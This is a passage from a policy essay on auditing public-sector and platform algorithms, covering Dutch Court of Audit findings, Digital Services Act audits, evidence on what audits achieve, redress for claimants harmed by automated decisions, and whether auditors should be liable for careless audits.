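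In a 2026 letter to parliament, *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025*, the court (in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer) reported on another police system, iTrechter, which applies profiles to personal data. The police had justified the characteristics in those profiles with objective information, which lowers the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination and had done no data protection impact assessment. For about half the profiles, they hadn't explicitly shown that they needed the personal data they used. Four years after the first audit, the same police force still had a gap in its checks for bias, although in a different system.

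At least one small improvement probably came from an audit. When the court examined three risk models for its 2024 audit, the tax authority's model for detecting VAT fraud wasn't in the public register. By June 2025 it was, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2024* (2025), but the benefits department's model was still missing.

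The result of three out of nine can't be generalised to the Dutch government as a whole. When members of parliament asked for an overall pass rate, the Netherlands Court of Audit replied in *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer betreffende overkoepelende / overige vragen* (2023) that it couldn't estimate one, because it had deliberately picked risky algorithms and nobody had a complete list to sample from. The court made progress on a list with *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), for which it asked 70 organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems that they were using or had used. The organisations hadn't weighed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% were in the register. The court now audits three algorithms a year, as the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*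 (2025) confirms. At that rate, auditing all 433 systems would take about 144 years.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act takes nearly the opposite approach, and on paper it has all the parts of accountability that Bovens describes. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year at their own expense (Google, 2025). The European Commission designates which ones are very large, meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform that doesn't get a positive audit opinion has a month to say what it will do about each recommendation, or to justify doing something else. The platforms publish the reports, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

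In the first round, published at the end of 2024, auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, reports that 18 of the 19 got adverse or qualified opinions. One negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform could meet nearly all its obligations and still be among the 18. Still, the opinions show that auditors whom platforms choose and pay will sometimes give them bad news. That is better than Gujarat's factories would lead one to expect, perhaps because a regulator that could impose large fines was going to read the reports.

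It is harder to say whether platforms then change. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X hired another firm, BDO, rather than work towards implementing FTI's recommendations. Companies change auditors for many reasons, but the rules should not leave people guessing whether criticism was one of them. Requiring companies to keep a critical auditor for at least one more round, or to let the regulator choose the replacement, would remove that suspicion.

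The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but the published audits can't have started that case, because the Commission had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits came out. Regulators do use the reports. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes the Commission and national authorities reviewing a year's worth of them to identify recurring risks.

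There are doubts about the audits themselves. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that the platforms had supplied some of the benchmarks for compliance. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how auditors checked three duties concerning algorithms, including the limits on profiling children, and remarked that little is known about whether such audits ensure compliance. The civil liberties group Liberties compared the platforms' first and second reports on risks to elections and public debate and found no meaningful change in how the platforms described or dealt with those risks. That comparison covers the platforms' own risk reports on one subject, so it doesn't rule out improvements elsewhere.

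| | Netherlands Court of Audit | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The state, by law | The platform, which also pays |
| Coverage | A few risky algorithms a year | Every designated service: 19 in the first round, 23 in the second |
| First result | 3 of 9 met all the requirements | 1 of 19 avoided an adverse or qualified opinion |
| What it can show | Whether a particular algorithm met a common set of requirements | Whether the same service's opinions change from year to year |
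| What it can't show | The failure rate across government, or whether audited bodies improve more than others | Whether a better opinion reflects a better platform or a different auditor |

Nobody knows how much the audits change behaviour, mainly because neither regime has a comparison group. All the large platforms came under the Act within a short time, and they faced new fines and heavy press attention as well. The Dutch could fix this more easily if the court listed 40 risky algorithms, audited 10 at random this year, and checked all 40 two years later with a short standard test. If the 10 had improved more than the other 30, the audits would be the likely reason.

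### Whether audits get in the way of something better

Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out what AI audits achieve. They collected 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, and reviewed the work of journalists, law firms, consultants, civil society groups and government bodies. They concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability that auditors intend. Journalists had the most impact. An investigation by The Markup, for instance, led to the end of an algorithm for allocating livers that had favoured rich patients in cities. Academic researchers seldom demanded anything specific, and the effects of their studies were usually unclear.

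The gap between journalists and academics is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. The researchers included every audit they could find at the academic conferences, but for journalism they picked two of the most prominent newsrooms. They left out general science journals such as *Science*, which published the study of the hospital software that treated cost as a measure of need. The manufacturer of that software had worked with its critics on a fix. They also counted investigations by Britain's data protection regulator as audits, including one that ended in a £12.7 million fine for TikTok. A regulator that can demand documents and issue fines will get further than an academic who can't.

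Some critics argue that audits can do harm by taking the place of stronger measures. A government that has ordered an audit can put off writing rules, and a company can point to an audit when somebody proposes a ban. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats Birhane and colleagues' warning that audits can reinforce existing inequalities of power and create only the impression of accountability. Perhaps the most serious worry is that asking how well a system meets the criteria can make its existence look like a settled matter. When Amsterdam's committee of welfare recipients objected to having a fraud model at all, the city responded by testing the model for bias.

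The critics can point to HireVue, which sells video interviews to employers. The company commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and defined the scope itself. It later stopped analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue's critics also said that it had misrepresented ORCAA's findings.

Defenders of audits can reply that findings become powerful once someone else acts on them. Journalists' tests of Facebook's advertising helped bring about a settlement with the US Justice Department that required the company to stop using a tool for targeting housing adverts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithm-calculated cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty,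 partly because it had never checked whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The police cited the manufacturer's commercial confidentiality, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

Defenders can also point out that switching a system off has drawbacks. The Netherlands Court of Audit noted that when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm for assessing personal care budgets, staff had more to do by hand and got fewer warnings of misuse. That is a reason to compare a system with whatever would replace it, as Amsterdam did.

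The defenders' examples also support the critics, because in each one a court or regulator compelled action. An audit without such a body behind it looks much like New York's, where most employers could stay silent without consequence. Audits are therefore a useful tool for regulators but a poor substitute for regulation. The city can address the worry about framing by letting the auditor conclude that the system should not be in use, and by requiring the council to vote on that option before any repairs.

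### What people can do with a finding

Most claimants will never read the audit, and its findings are about groups, whereas a claimant has to win an individual case. A finding that 30% of letters give the wrong reason doesn't prove that a particular claimant's letter did, but it gives her grounds to ask for the calculation behind her letter. It also makes "the computer is reliable" a much weaker answer from the city.

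The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how people can be harmed when they can't contest a decision. The tax authorities used a risk model that discriminated against parents and wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. According to an Amnesty report covered by Dutch News (2021), the lack of transparency and accountability pushed the victims into "a vortex of bureaucratic and opaque legal procedures" with no effective remedy. The Dutch privacy regulator has since warned that government agencies were still widely using ill-considered algorithms that discriminate (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

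A claimant can use a right to challenge a decision only if she knows that a system was involved, can see the facts it used, and can reach an official who can overturn the result and hasn't already approved it. She also needs money in the meantime, because a successful appeal after four months comes too late for a family that lost its flat in the second month. The city could keep paying during a challenge unless it has evidence of fraud beyond the system's score. It would lose some money to people who turn out to owe it, and the council should see an estimate of the loss.

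Appeals alone will miss most of the victims, because the people most harmed are often the least able to complain. When the auditor finds a fault that affected a whole group, the city should find those people and correct the harm without making them apply. It has a list of everyone who scored between 55 and 59 while the lower cut-off was in force. It can reopen their claims, repay what it wrongly withheld, add any late fees families had to pay their landlords, and write to explain what went wrong.

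If the city refuses, a claimant can go to an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court, depending on the decision. The published report may be her best evidence, which is another reason for the audit contract to guarantee publication. New York's candidates are in a weaker position. They can sue under discrimination law, but if they don't know that software rejected them, they have little reason to consult a lawyer.

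### Whether auditors should pay for their mistakes

Suppose the auditor had passed the summariser, and the leak came to light six months later. The city could sue for breach of contract if the work was careless. The claimant whose diagnosis leaked has no contract with the auditor, and courts have generally been reluctant to help people in her position. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on the accounts to buy shares. Judges feared that auditors would otherwise face unlimited claims from people they had never heard of.

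The closest precedent for AI may be the case of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. It was acting as a notified body, the kind of organisation that will assess some high-risk AI under EU law. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to inspect products or make unannounced visits, but must be alert and act on signs of trouble. The court left compensation to national law. The woman who brought the case lost in Germany, while an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent in 2021. A claimant's chances against an AI certifier may likewise depend on where she lives.

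The argument for making auditors liable is that they would be more careful if they could have to pay damages for a false pass. A credible threat of damages might work like the re-checks and accuracy-based pay in Gujarat. Liability would also give victims someone to claim from if the software company had gone bankrupt.

The arguments against auditor liability are practical. AI auditing has few settled standards, so a court would struggle to say what a competent auditor would have done. Small firms might be unable to get insurance, leaving the market to the big accounting firms. Auditors who feared a lawsuit might also write more disclaimers and fewer useful conclusions. Even careful auditors will sometimes miss a rare fault.

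A sensible rule would make auditors liable for carelessness and dishonesty but not for honest error. The auditor who tested 300 letters, reported the limit on what they could show and missed a rare fault should owe nothing. One who wrote "no leaks" after reading 12 letters should pay damages to the city, and also to claimants if the contract names them among the report's users. Capping damages and requiring insurance would keep small firms in business. The auditor's liability should come on top of the city's and the company's, because otherwise they could escape responsibility by paying for an audit.

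Auditors can also wrongly condemn a sound system. A company with lawyers is far more likely to sue over that than a claimant is to sue over a false pass, so in practice liability may push auditors towards leniency. Outside investigators are the most exposed, and Birhane and colleagues describe them as vulnerable to corporate retaliation and working without legal protection. If legislators make careless auditors liable, they should also protect people who test a system in good faith, publish their methods and turn out to be wrong.
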